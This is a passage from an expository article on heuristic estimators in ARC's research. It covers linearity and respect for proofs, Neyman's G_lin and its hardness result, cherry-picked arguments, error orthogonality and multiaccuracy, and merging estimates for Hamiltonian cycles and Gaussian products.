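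Four of the properties are formal: constants; linearity; repetition and order; and respect for proofs, once someone has chosen a proof system. The other two are still informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related". Both are hard to define. The identity for a³ + b³ = c³, for example, looks like routine algebra but changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

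### Why the midpoint rule fails

Linearity excludes even the midpoint estimator, which averages the best proved lower and upper bounds. This estimator respects proofs, since the midpoint of two bounds lies between them. Its estimate doesn't depend on the order of the proofs, and a proof that doesn't improve either bound doesn't change it.

But take two bits A and B about which nobody can prove anything further, and consider the four products

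AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B).

Each product is either 0 or 1, so the midpoint rule estimates each as 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products equals 1, whatever A and B are, so their sum is 1. Multiplying out proves this, and given that proof the midpoint rule estimates the sum as 1, which is half the total of its estimates for the individual products. With ten unknown bits there are 1,024 such products, and the estimates add up to 512 instead of 1. The presumption of independence estimates each of the four products as 1/4, and these estimates correctly add up to 1.

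The rule goes wrong because it estimates each quantity separately. A natural fix is to choose all the estimates together, so that they are consistent with one another and with everything proved so far.

### Linearity and proofs together

In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) worked out how far this repair goes for Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit combines n input bits into one output bit through gates such as AND and OR. The quantity to estimate is p(C), the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which the circuit C outputs 1.

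For circuits, linearity takes a special form. Fixing one input bit xᵢ at 0 or at 1 gives two smaller circuits, and the estimate for C should be the average of the estimates for those two:

G(C | Π) = ½ G(C[xᵢ = 0] | Π) + ½ G(C[xᵢ = 1] | Π).

Fixing the remaining bits one at a time shows that G's estimate for C must equal the average of its estimates for all 2ⁿ individual inputs. Those individual estimates can be wrong because G doesn't run the circuit on an input, although doing so is easy, unless Π contains the calculation.

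Respect for proofs covers any proved inequality of the form a₁p(C₁) + … + aₖp(Cₖ) ≤ b. It requires a fast procedure that turns the proof into an argument that makes G's estimates obey the same inequality. Neyman leaves out other kinds of constraint because a sensible estimate can violate them. For example, given a proof that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, an estimate of 1/2 is sensible even though the true value can't be 1/2.

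He then constructs an estimator, G_lin, and proves that it has both properties. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. It checks every argument and keeps the inequalities that have valid proofs. It then adds relations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different bits fixed, such as p(C[x₁ = 0]) + p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 2p(C). Finally, it uses a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities to find numbers that satisfy all of them. Such numbers must exist, because the true values are one solution.

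For versions of a circuit that no proof mentions, G_lin builds a simple model of the circuit's behaviour. The model gives a weight to each combination of fixed bits that appears in the inequalities, and its prediction for an input is the sum of the weights of the combinations that the input matches.

For example, suppose the circuit is x₁ AND x₂, and Π contains three proofs: that the circuit outputs 1 on a quarter of all inputs, that it never outputs 1 when x₁ = 0, and that it never does when x₂ = 0. Solving for the weights gives 3/4 for the set of all inputs, −1/2 for the set with x₁ = 0, and −1/2 for the set with x₂ = 0.

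| x₁ | x₂ | True output | G_lin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The predictions average 1/4 overall, 0 over the two rows with x₁ = 0, and 0 over the two rows with x₂ = 0. So G_lin respects all three proofs, even though every prediction is wrong and one is negative. A further proof that the output on (0, 0) is at least 0 would remove the negative prediction. But a circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ facts of this kind, and under respect for proofs, a single general proof ("the output is never negative, for any input") can't replace all of them.

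G_lin's estimates are also arbitrary, as Neyman says. When many sets of numbers satisfy the inequalities, G_lin uses whichever set the solving method finds. If no argument mentions a circuit, there are no weights to add up and the estimate is 0, even if the circuit always outputs 1. If Π shows only that circuits A and B each output 1 half the time, G_lin returns 0 for the circuit "A AND B", while the presumption of independence would give 1/4.

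A less arbitrary choice is the centroid, the average of all the points that satisfy the inequalities. Computing it exactly is infeasible, but sampling gives a good approximation. Suppose we know nothing about three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃ except that each p lies between 0 and 1. The centroid puts each at 1/2, which seems right. Now let C be the circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, and add the facts that p(C) is no larger than any of the three and no smaller than p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2. These facts hold for any three circuits, so they give no information about C₁, but the estimate of p(C₁) rises to 14/25. This breaks the fourth property. The estimate rises because p(C) must be close to 0 when p(C₁) is, which leaves few possible points. Higher values of p(C₁) leave more, and the centroid moves towards them.

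### Keeping probabilities between 0 and 1

Neyman proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and always give estimates between 0 and 1 for Boolean circuits. The last property would rule out absurd estimates, such as −1/4 for an output bit. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a logical formula. Hardly any computer scientists expect the two classes to be equal.

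The two-bit example shows the idea of the proof. The two predictions with x₁ = 0 must average 0, so if neither can be negative, both must be 0. The same is true of the two with x₂ = 0. The overall average must be 1/4, so the prediction for (1, 1) must be 1. Given the three proofs and the limits, the estimator must give the exact output on every input.

Neyman does the same with a circuit that evaluates logical formulas. Each formula has k clauses, each with three variables, any of which may be negated, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true entry. The circuit's inputs are the values of the variables and k × 3 bits that specify which entries are negated. If all the input bits are random, each clause has a 1/8 chance of failing, and it is easy to prove that the circuit outputs 1 on exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs. Each clause can fail in eight ways, and for each there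 is a short proof that the output is 0.

That makes 8k + 1 short proofs. Since no estimate can be negative, the estimate is 0 on every input where the output is 0. Since no estimate can exceed 1 and the overall average is (7/8)ᵏ, the estimate is 1 on every other input. Fixing the negation bits selects one formula. By linearity, the estimate is then the exact fraction of variable settings that make this formula true, and multiplying by the number of settings counts its solutions. An estimator that did all this in polynomial time would therefore solve a #P-hard problem in polynomial time.

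The six properties don't include a requirement that probability estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the six are incompatible. It does mean that a fast estimator with linearity and respect for proofs must sometimes return a probability below 0 or above 1 when it hasn't been given a proof that rules this out. Avoiding such estimates requires weakening linearity or respect for proofs, or accepting an estimator that is too slow to use. Neyman keeps both properties and looks for further requirements, including that the estimator should be unable to predict its own later revisions.

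### Has any estimator met all six?

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all of these properties. The closest they had was cumulant propagation, which tracks averages and correlations through a calculation. They said it has five of the properties but doesn't respect proofs, because it can give a negative estimate for a squared quantity. G_lin respects proofs and is linear, but it doesn't presume independence. In 2024 Neyman left open whether an estimator with all the properties exists, and he wasn't convinced that he and his collaborators had found the right list.

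The algorithm for multilayer perceptrons that Wu and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't settle whether an estimator can have all six properties, because four of them concern how an estimate should respond to arguments, and the algorithm doesn't take any. Two of the six also lack a definition, so nobody can yet prove that an estimator has them all.

### Sound arguments that make the estimate worse

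One might expect a seventh property, that a new argument never moves the estimate further from the truth:

|G(X | π*, π₁, …, πₘ) − X| ≤ |G(X | π₁, …, πₘ) − X|.

New arguments can make even an ideal reasoner's estimate less accurate, so Christiano and colleagues deliberately don't require estimators to avoid this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for each is 0, so the estimate for A + B + C is also 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate for the sum must become 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

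To avoid this, the estimator would need information about B and C that is not in any argument it has been given. We can still hope that its estimates improve on average. Given A = 1, the four combinations of B and C make the sum 3, 1, 1 or −1. If they are equally likely, the mean squared error is 3 for the old estimate of 0 and 2 for the new estimate of 1, although the proof makes the estimate worse in the one case where the sum is −1.

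This average assumes that whoever proved A = 1 didn't look at B and C first.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

A proof brings us closer to the truth regardless of who wrote it or why, but a heuristic argument might not. Christiano and colleagues give increasingly severe examples of this. In each one, the estimator must estimate a sum of terms with no apparent pattern, and the only possible arguments are calculations of individual terms.

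A sum of one million terms, each +1 or −1, is probably within a thousand or two of zero if the signs behave like coin flips. Someone who wants a low estimate can calculate all the terms and present only the roughly half a million that equal −1, which lowers the estimate to about −500,000. Every calculation is correct, but the estimate is far worse than the 0 an estimator could have returned with no arguments. It stays far too low until someone presents a large fraction of the other terms.

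With infinitely many terms, the estimate may never recover. Let the terms be ±1/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3, …. Their squares have a finite sum, about 3.6, so if the signs behave like coin flips, the total is almost surely finite and typically around 2 in size. But the positive terms alone diverge, and so do the negative ones. However many terms the estimator has been given, someone can push the estimate as high or as low as they like by presenting more terms of one sign.

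Adding an opponent would not necessarily restore the balance. Suppose two debaters take turns presenting terms, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. Christiano and colleagues change the example so that a third of the numerators are +2 and the rest are −1. The numerators still average zero, and the total is still finite. But each debater presents only one term per turn, and a +2 moves the estimate further than a −1. The first debater's k-th term comes from around x = 3k and adds about 0.96/k^(2/3). The second debater's comes from around x = 1.5k, since −1 is twice as common, and subtracts only about 0.76/k^(2/3). These differences add up without limit, so the estimate goes to infinity even when both debaters play as well as they can.

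The last example shows that an estimate may never settle down, even when the quantity has provable bounds. It uses the terms ±1/x^(2/3) again but cuts the total off at −1 and 1, so the answer provably lies in that range. Someone presents negative terms until they add up to −100, which takes around 150,000 of them. The remaining terms will almost certainly not make up the difference, so a sensible estimator returns a number very close to −1. Then someone presents positive terms until the running total passes +100, and the estimate jumps to nearly +1. The negative and positive terms never run out, so the estimate can keep switching forever, whatever the true answer is.

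Information about how the arguments were selected would help. If an estimator were given the information that someone had searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, it could take into account that the search found nothing stronger. But G receives only the arguments, not who chose them or why. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit. They regard G's output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they advise caution about estimates based on arguments from an untrusted source.

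They also think that cherry-picking may be a problem only for badly behaved quantities, like these sums whose positive and negative parts are each infinite. They can't say exactly which quantities are affected, and they were disappointed that having provable bounds isn't enough to make a quantity safe. Their larger aim is an estimator that, once it has a formal version of a good argument, such as the one for twin primes, stays close to the resulting estimate even if an adversary chooses all the other arguments. They write that if some subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on ordinary quantities too, this aim would be impossible and the whole project would be in doubt.

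## Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Neyman's estimator G_lin is linear and respects proofs, but it returns 0 for any circuit that no argument mentions. The fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 can't be negative, so if this estimate is wrong, it must be too low. To address such predictable errors, Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 the further requirement that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They call this the principle of unpredictable errors and modeled it on a rule from probability theory.

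### The rule for an ideal reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every possibility and revises these probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence arrives. If she expects the next piece of evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. So her current estimate must equal her expected future estimate. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

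Suppose she is estimating one roll of a fair die, and someone is about to tell her whether it is a six. Her current estimate is 3.5. It will rise to 6 if the roll is a six and otherwise fall to 3, the average of 1 to 5. A fall is five times as likely as a rise, so in one sense she can predict the direction. But the rise would be five times as large, so her revised estimates average 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 6 = 3.5. The rule excludes only changes that are predictable on average.

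The general form is the law of iterated expectations:

E[ E[Y | H] | H′ ] = E[Y | H′].

Here H′ is some information about Y, and H is the same information plus some more. A stronger law adds that the error left after learning H is uncorrelated with any estimate based on H:

E[ (Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′ ] = 0.

This law has no standard name, and Christiano and colleagues call it the projection law. To see why it holds for the die, let H be whether the roll is even, let H′ be no information, and let X be 1 if the roll is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. If the roll is even, its estimate is 4, the possible errors are −2, 0 and 2, and the estimate of X is 2/3. If the roll is odd, its estimate is 3, the possible errors are the same, and the estimate of X is 1/3. The errors average zero in both cases, so they still average zero after we multiply them by the estimate of X in each case. If X is always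 1, the projection law reduces to the law of iterated expectations.

### Iterated estimation

To get a property of heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues replace the expectation E with G, and the information with sets of arguments. G has the iterated estimation property if, for every Y and every Π′ ⊆ Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is the estimate that G would return given all the arguments in Π. The outer G estimates that number from the smaller set Π′.

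In the earlier example of the sum of twenty square-root digits, the estimate given π₁₀₁ is 90.5. Adding π₁₀₂ will change the estimate to 86 plus the sixth digit of √102, since the first digit is 5 and the other eighteen contribute 81. Until someone calculates the new digit, every value from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The later estimate therefore lies between 86 and 95 and averages 90.5, so G( G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁ ) should also be 90.5.

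The digit is 4, which makes the inner estimate exactly 90. The outer G could discover this because the expression it is estimating contains π₁₀₂, but Christiano and colleagues don't want it to. Combining arguments is difficult in general, and G is supposed to use only the arguments it has received, so the outer G should treat the inner estimate as another number that nobody has calculated yet.

### Error orthogonality

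The counterpart of the projection law is error orthogonality. It requires that, for all X and Y and all Π₁, Π₂ ⊆ Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of another quantity X. The outer G estimates their product, which gives their covariance as judged from Π₂. If this covariance were nonzero, the estimate of X would help to predict the error, and adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would be an improvement.

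For the digits, let X be the sixth digit of √101. The property covers only the first two rows of this table, because in the other two Π₁ or Π₂ contains an argument that Π lacks.

| Behind the estimate of Y (Π) | Behind the estimate of X (Π₁) | Given to the outer G (Π₂) | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | nothing | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
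| nothing | π₁₀₁ | nothing | 8.25 |

In the top row, the estimate of X is 5. The outer G has no information suggesting that the estimate of Y is too high or too low, so the expected error is 0 and the product is 5 × 0. In the next row, the outer G has no information about the digit, but the estimate of Y already includes it, whatever it is, so the expected error is still 0.

The 2.25 arises because the outer G has an argument, π₁₀₁, that the estimate of Y did not use. With π₁₀₁, the outer G estimates Y at 90.5, while the estimate being examined is 90, so the expected error is 0.5. The estimate of X without any argument is 4.5, and 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. This is not a flaw in the estimator, since additional arguments are bound to reveal errors in earlier estimates.

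In the bottom row, the estimate of Y stays at 90 whatever the digit is, while the estimate of X equals the digit. A high digit therefore goes with a total above 90. Christiano and colleagues say only that the product is positive. If the digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the product equals the digit's variance, 8.25.

Iterated estimation is not quite a special case of error orthogonality. Setting X = 1 leaves the factor G(1 | Π₁) in the formula. This factor equals 1, but the expression contains a whole program, and G need not treat it like the constant 1. To derive iterated estimation, one must also assume that multiplying by this factor leaves an estimate unchanged.

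Neyman's thesis includes a related property, "pulling out known factors". For Π′ ⊆ Π, it requires that

G( G(X | Π′) · Y | Π ) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

If both sets contain only π₁₀₁, the estimate of X is 5, so the estimate of the product has to be 5 × 90.5 = 452.5. Here too, G has to estimate an expression that contains its own output.

### The trouble with estimating one's own output

An estimator might satisfy these properties by a trick. To estimate any expression of the form G(Y | Π) from only a subset Π′ of Π, it could return G(Y | Π′). Iterated estimation would then hold however badly it estimated everything else.

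An estimator could guess 9 for every digit it has no information about. It would estimate the sum of twenty digits at 180, and π₁₀₁ would lower this to 176. No later proof can raise the estimate, because no digit exceeds 9. But with the trick added, the estimator returns 180 when it estimates its own later estimate, as iterated estimation requires.

Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how G handles expressions in general. They compare G with a proof checker given the statement "if this checker accepts π as a proof of x, then x is true". For any particular π and x, the statement has a proof. If the checker accepts π, then π itself proves x, and if it doesn't, a record of the checker's run shows that the condition is false. A good checker verifies these proofs like any others, without a special rule. An estimator that also has to be linear and respect proofs might be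 unable to use the trick, but the researchers leave this open.

Even without the trick, the properties give little help in designing G. A designer would like to know what G should return for simple inputs, such as a product of two unknown bits. But even the simplest equation that follows from either property involves estimating an expression that contains G's own code, which nobody has written yet.

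### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

To avoid these difficulties, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average. They choose a probability distribution D over problems similar to Y and ask whether the errors are predictable across D. Let f(Y) be an estimator and X a predictor, meaning some number that we can calculate for each problem. Then f is X-accurate over D if

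E[ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0,

where the average runs over problems drawn from D. With X = 1, this says that f has the right average. If f is accurate with respect to itself, so that its errors are uncorrelated with its own estimates, it is self-accurate. And if S is a set of predictors, f is S-multiaccurate when it is X-accurate for every X in S.

The term "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that passes each of a given set of statistical tests for bias. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum and a 2019 paper by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou. Suppose a bank predicts that every applicant has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan, but the true rate is 5 per cent in one half of the applicants and 15 per cent in the other. The prediction is right on average, but it fails the test in which X is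 1 for applicants in the first half and 0 for the rest.

The definition amounts to saying that no multiple of X can be added to f to improve it. If we add cX to the estimate, the mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c·E[(Y − f)X] + c²·E[X²].

Unless X is always zero, the expected squared error of f + cX is smallest at c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²], which is zero exactly when f is X-accurate. Similarly, if f is accurate for each of several predictors, adding a weighted sum of them to f cannot reduce its expected squared error.

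For self-accuracy, the multiple is of f, so an estimator that isn't self-accurate can be improved by scaling all its estimates by the same factor.

### Estimating 2c₁ + 3c₂

Suppose each problem is to find 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is trivial to compute, so the definitions are easy to check. Christiano and colleagues consider the estimator f = 3c₂, which leaves out the first term, so its error is always 2c₁.

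The estimator is right on average because its error, 2c₁, averages zero. It is also self-accurate, because the error times the estimate is 6c₁c₂, which averages zero since c₁ and c₂ are independent. But it is not c₁-accurate, because the error times c₁ is 2c₁², which averages 2. The formula for the best correction gives c = 2/1 = 2, and adding 2c₁ makes the estimator exact.

A few other estimators show how loosely the three conditions are connected.

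| Estimator | Right on average? | c₁-accurate? | Self-accurate? | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| 1.5 + 1.5c₂ | no | no | yes | 8.5 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The estimator 2c₁ meets all three conditions, but its mean squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂, which fails one of them. An estimator that is accurate with respect to c₁ takes full account of c₁, but its estimates may still be far from the truth. The estimator 2c₁ + c₂ gives c₂ too little weight, and because it isn't self-accurate, multiplying it by 1.4 lowers its mean squared error from 4 to 3.2.

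Even if f is accurate with respect to g, and g with respect to h, f may also fail to be accurate with respect to h. For instance, suppose the quantity being estimated, Y, has mean zero, and let f = Y + 1, g = Y and h = 1. The error of f is always −1, which is uncorrelated with g, and g has no error, but f fails with respect to h because its average is 1 instead of 0. So one has to check f against every predictor separately.

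### The link to least squares

Ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others, uses the weighted sum β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ with the smallest mean squared error. Adding another weighted sum of the same predictors cannot reduce this error, so the prediction is multiaccurate with respect to all of them. It is the only weighted sum of the predictors with this property. It is also self-accurate, because any multiple of it is a weighted sum of the predictors.

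The square-root digits fit this pattern. Suppose we pick twenty consecutive whole numbers at random from a long range in which the sixth digits of the square roots are evenly spread and uncorrelated. Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the digit for the first number. Always guessing 90 for Y is right on average, but guessing 9 for every digit is not. Guessing 90 is still not X-accurate, because (Y − 90) · X averages 8.25. The same figure appears in the bottom row of the earlier table, but here it is an average over a collection of problems and doesn't depend on what G returns. Least squares with the predictors 1 and X gives 85.5 + X, which is what G should return after a proof of the first digit.

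To apply accuracy to heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues had to change what an argument is. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 is no use for a different set of roots. So an argument becomes a program that G runs on whichever Y it receives, such as "calculate the sixth digit of the first root". G is then X-accurate if there is a short set of arguments Π_X such that

E[ (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X ] = 0

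for every Π that includes Π_X. Here "short" means that running the arguments takes no more than polynomial time, compared with the time needed to calculate X. Otherwise Π_X could simply make G compute Y exactly. G is self-accurate if its error given a set of arguments is always uncorrelated with its estimate given any smaller set.

The equation must hold for every Π that includes Π_X, so adding more arguments can't make G inaccurate for X. If Alice's argument makes G accurate for one predictor and Bob's for another, G must be accurate for both when it receives both arguments. Iterated estimation requires only that G's estimates agree with one another, whereas accuracy requires G to be able to use the predictors.

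### Why the researchers rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original properties. They tested accuracy on two problems. For the average product of correlated normal variables, even finding the right weights for two simple estimates can be #P-hard. For the permanent of a matrix, requiring accuracy excludes an estimate that seems natural.

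They think perhaps the greatest limitation is that the choice of the distribution D seems arbitrary. For the square-root digits, suppose D consists of runs of twenty consecutive numbers up to 400. About one number in twenty is then a perfect square, whose root has sixth digit 0. If the other digits average 4.5, the average total is about 86, and always guessing 90 is no longer accurate. For numbers around a billion, perfect squares are so rare that 90 is right again. The actual problem concerns the numbers from 101 to 120, which include no perfect squares, and the definition of accuracy doesn't specify which distribution to use for them. G is supposed to return the best guess given Π, and Π doesn't include a distribution of similar problems.

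They still believe that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle. They instead ask whether any formal version fits our intuitive sense of how an estimator should behave. They want a property that works together with linearity and respect for proofs. Some algorithm should be able to satisfy all three, and any algorithm that does should reasonably capture what a best guess is. They find it plausible that such a property exists but have no candidate that meets these requirements. In its summary of the paper, ARC also leaves the correct formalisation open.

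Solving this problem would not deal with cherry-picked arguments, such as one that calculates only the positive terms of a sum. If G isn't required to detect the selection, the researchers would like a separate measure of quality that gives such arguments a low score. They suggest penalising an argument for each calculation it contains. A cherry-picked argument would still skew G's estimate, but a search for good arguments would favour short explanations over long lists of terms.

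### After 2024

ARC's 2026 overview of its research contains no new formal version of the principle. Its central aim is the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every type of computation has a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of work. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of the computation, without running it on sampled inputs. Wu and colleagues credit the broad conjecture to 2025 work by Neyman and others.

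Many of ARC's newer algorithms still use an informal idea related to error orthogonality. They build an estimate from terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, which means that ARC's gambler with limited computing power would see no more connection between them than between the next election result and the trillionth digit of π. ARC doesn't formally define this kind of correlation in the overview, and says there that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either.

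The average-case version of the conjecture measures error over random instances, such as networks with random weights, so it depends on a distribution just as accuracy does. But it requires the error to be small, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with the predictors. If the mean squared error is ε², the average of the error times X can't exceed ε times the root mean square of X, for any predictor X. An estimator with a small enough error is therefore nearly accurate for every predictor at once, so the predictors don't have to be listed.

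That guarantee covers random networks as a group, and a trained network is not typical of them. ARC's current idea is to treat the trained network's weights as typical of some other distribution, and to give the estimator a description of that distribution as advice. The choice of distribution would then become part of the argument. ARC says that its thinking here is half-baked and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

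## Combining several arguments into one estimate

Two sound arguments about the same quantity can lead to different numbers, and G has to return a single estimate that reflects both. Averaging the two numbers works poorly because it ignores how much the arguments have in common. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues called merging arguments one of the core challenges in constructing an estimator. They wrote that it would be a serious obstacle to the project if some arguments had no plausible merge. They tried merging on a problem about graphs.

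### Cycles in a graph

A weighted directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, with a number on each arrow from one vertex to another. A Hamiltonian cycle follows the arrows through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the numbers on its arrows. The problem is to find the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles. A graph with n vertices has (n − 1)! of them, or about 120 quadrillion when n is 20. Even deciding whether any cycle has a non-zero weight is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works.

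Three vertices are enough to show how the estimates work. Let the arrows have these weights.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | – | 2 | 4 |
| from 2 | 2 | – | 8 |
| from 3 | 3 | 6 | – |

There are two cycles. Going 1, 2, 3 and back to 1 gives 2 × 8 × 3 = 48, and going the other way round gives 4 × 6 × 2 = 48, so the total is 96.

The crudest estimate uses only the average weight of an arrow, 25/6. If we assume that the weights of three random arrows are unrelated to whether the arrows form a cycle, the estimate is S₀ = 2 × (25/6)³, or about 144.7.

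But a cycle leaves every vertex exactly once. The arrows out of the three vertices average 3, 5 and 4.5, so a better estimate is S_out = 2 × 3 × 5 × 4.5 = 135. A cycle also enters every vertex exactly once. The arrows into the vertices average 2.5, 4 and 6, which gives S_in = 2 × 2.5 × 4 × 6 = 120.

To merge them, Christiano and colleagues presume independence once more. Taking account of the outgoing arrows multiplies the crude estimate by 135/144.7, and taking account of the incoming arrows multiplies it by 120/144.7. If these two corrections are unrelated, we should apply both, which gives

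S_out × S_in / S₀ ≈ 112.

(The formula printed in the 2022 paper has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which seems to be a slip. With every weight equal to 1, only the version without it gives the right total.)

The merged estimate is lower than both of the estimates it combines, and closer to the truth. Averaging those two would have given 127.5. Each argument gives a separate reason to lower the crude estimate, so together they should lower it further than either does alone.

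If some weights are negative, S_out and S_in can have opposite signs. Christiano and colleagues then estimate the totals for positive-weight and negative-weight cycles separately, and subtract. The result can be very inaccurate when the two totals nearly cancel. This is expected, since even finding the sign of the overall total is #P-hard.

### When the merge fails

The merge's extra presumption is that two events in a random experiment are independent. The experiment draws n arrows with replacement, choosing each arrow with probability proportional to its weight. The first event is that exactly one drawn arrow leaves each vertex, and the second is that exactly one enters each vertex. The drawn arrows can form a cycle only if both events occur.

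Christiano and colleagues found that the merged estimate is better than both S_out and S_in on many kinds of random graph. But on some natural kinds, such as graphs where a few weights are enormous, it is much worse than even the crude S₀.

For example, if the weight from vertex 1 to vertex 2 is 100 and all the others are 1, the total is 101, and S_out and S_in both equal it exactly. But S₀ is about 10,719, so the merged estimate is 101 × 101 / 10,719, or about 0.95, which is about a hundred times too small.

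The heavy arrow causes this. It is so likely to come up that the three draws usually include it at least twice, and both events fail whenever any arrow repeats. The events are therefore strongly correlated, and multiplying their probabilities counts the chance of avoiding a repeat twice. We can correct for this by treating the events as independent only among draws without a repeat, which means dividing the product of their probabilities by the chance that no arrow repeats. That chance is about 0.5 per cent in the example, compared with 56 per cent when all the weights are equal. Allowing for the difference brings the estimate back to 101.

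In larger graphs the chance of no repeat is itself hard to compute, so Christiano and colleagues estimate it by presuming that repeats of different arrows are independent. They report that the corrected estimate is typically much better than S_out or S_in. As in Tao's advanced heuristic, someone noticed a common cause and conditioned on it. Neither original argument involves repeated arrows, so an estimator given only those two would have had no basis for the correction.

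A calculation of one particular cycle's weight is easy to merge with any of the other arguments. In the first graph, the merged estimate of 112 is 56 for each of the two cycles. If a calculation shows that one of them weighs 48, the estimate for the total falls by 8, to 104. Christiano and colleagues would leave the estimate for the other cycle at 56, whereas a sampling method would lower it too.

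### Merging by least squares

Each of these merges required some thought about the particular problem. A general method would be better. An obvious candidate is to apply ordinary least squares to the available estimates over a distribution of similar problems.

For two estimates f₁ and f₂ of a quantity Y, the best weights β₁ and β₂ satisfy

β₁E[f₁²] + β₂E[f₁f₂] = E[Yf₁]

β₁E[f₁f₂] + β₂E[f₂²] = E[Yf₂].

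Suppose that both estimates have mean zero and equal variance, and are self-accurate, so that E[Yf₁] = E[f₁²] and likewise for f₂. If their correlation is ρ, both weights are 1/(1 + ρ). When ρ = 0, the estimates are uncorrelated and the merge adds them. When ρ = 1, they are the same estimate and the merge gives each copy a weight of one half, so repeating an argument does not change the merged estimate.

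Least squares would give the accuracy that Christiano and colleagues were looking for in 2024, but the correlations are hard to find. Estimating them by sampling can take exponentially many samples. For example, if the estimates f₁ and f₂ are both the product of the same n independent standard normal variables, f₁f₂ has mean 1 but variance 3ⁿ − 1, which is about 3.5 billion for n = 20. Calculating the correlations exactly can also be infeasible, as Christiano and colleagues showed with a problem about Gaussian variables.

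### The expected product of Gaussian variables

Random variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. If their means are all zero, their covariances determine their joint distribution. The task is to find the average of the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ from those covariances. Christiano and colleagues chose it because it is one of the simplest estimation problems whose answer is infeasible to compute exactly. It also captures the main difficulty in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies, since the average of a sum is just the sum of the averages, but products have no such general rule.

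In 1918 Leon Isserlis proved a formula for this average. Writing Cᵢⱼ for the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the formula for four variables is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

The formula has one term for each way of dividing the four variables into pairs. As a check, if all four are the same variable with variance 1, the formula gives 3, which is the average of the fourth power of a standard normal variable.

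Each term is also the estimate that a presumption of independence would give. For example, if we treat Z₁Z₂ as independent of Z₃Z₄, the average of the whole product is C₁₂C₃₄. The exact answer is the sum of the three estimates obtained this way.

For any even n, the formula has one term for every way of pairing up all n variables. Four variables have 3 pairings, but 20 variables have 654,729,075. This sum is the hafnian of the covariance matrix, and computing it exactly is #P-hard. The fastest algorithm listed in *Using Gaussian Boson Samplers to Approximate Gaussian Expectation Problems* (2025) takes on the order of n³ × 2^(n/2) steps. The paper also notes that no known polynomial-time algorithm approximates the hafnian to within a fixed percentage, even when no entry of the matrix is negative.

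An estimate can include only some of the pairings and still cover a huge number of them with little computation. For example, we can split 100 variables into 25 groups of four, apply the three-term formula to each group, and multiply the results. Expanding this product would give about 847 billion pairings, but computing it takes only 25 short sums and some multiplications. Christiano and colleagues study all partial sums that one can build by adding and multiplying smaller ones.

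The problems are covariance matrices whose off-diagonal entries are independent standard normal draws. Each pairing's product then has mean zero and variance 1, and the products of different pairings are uncorrelated. Every partial sum is therefore self-accurate, and the covariance of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

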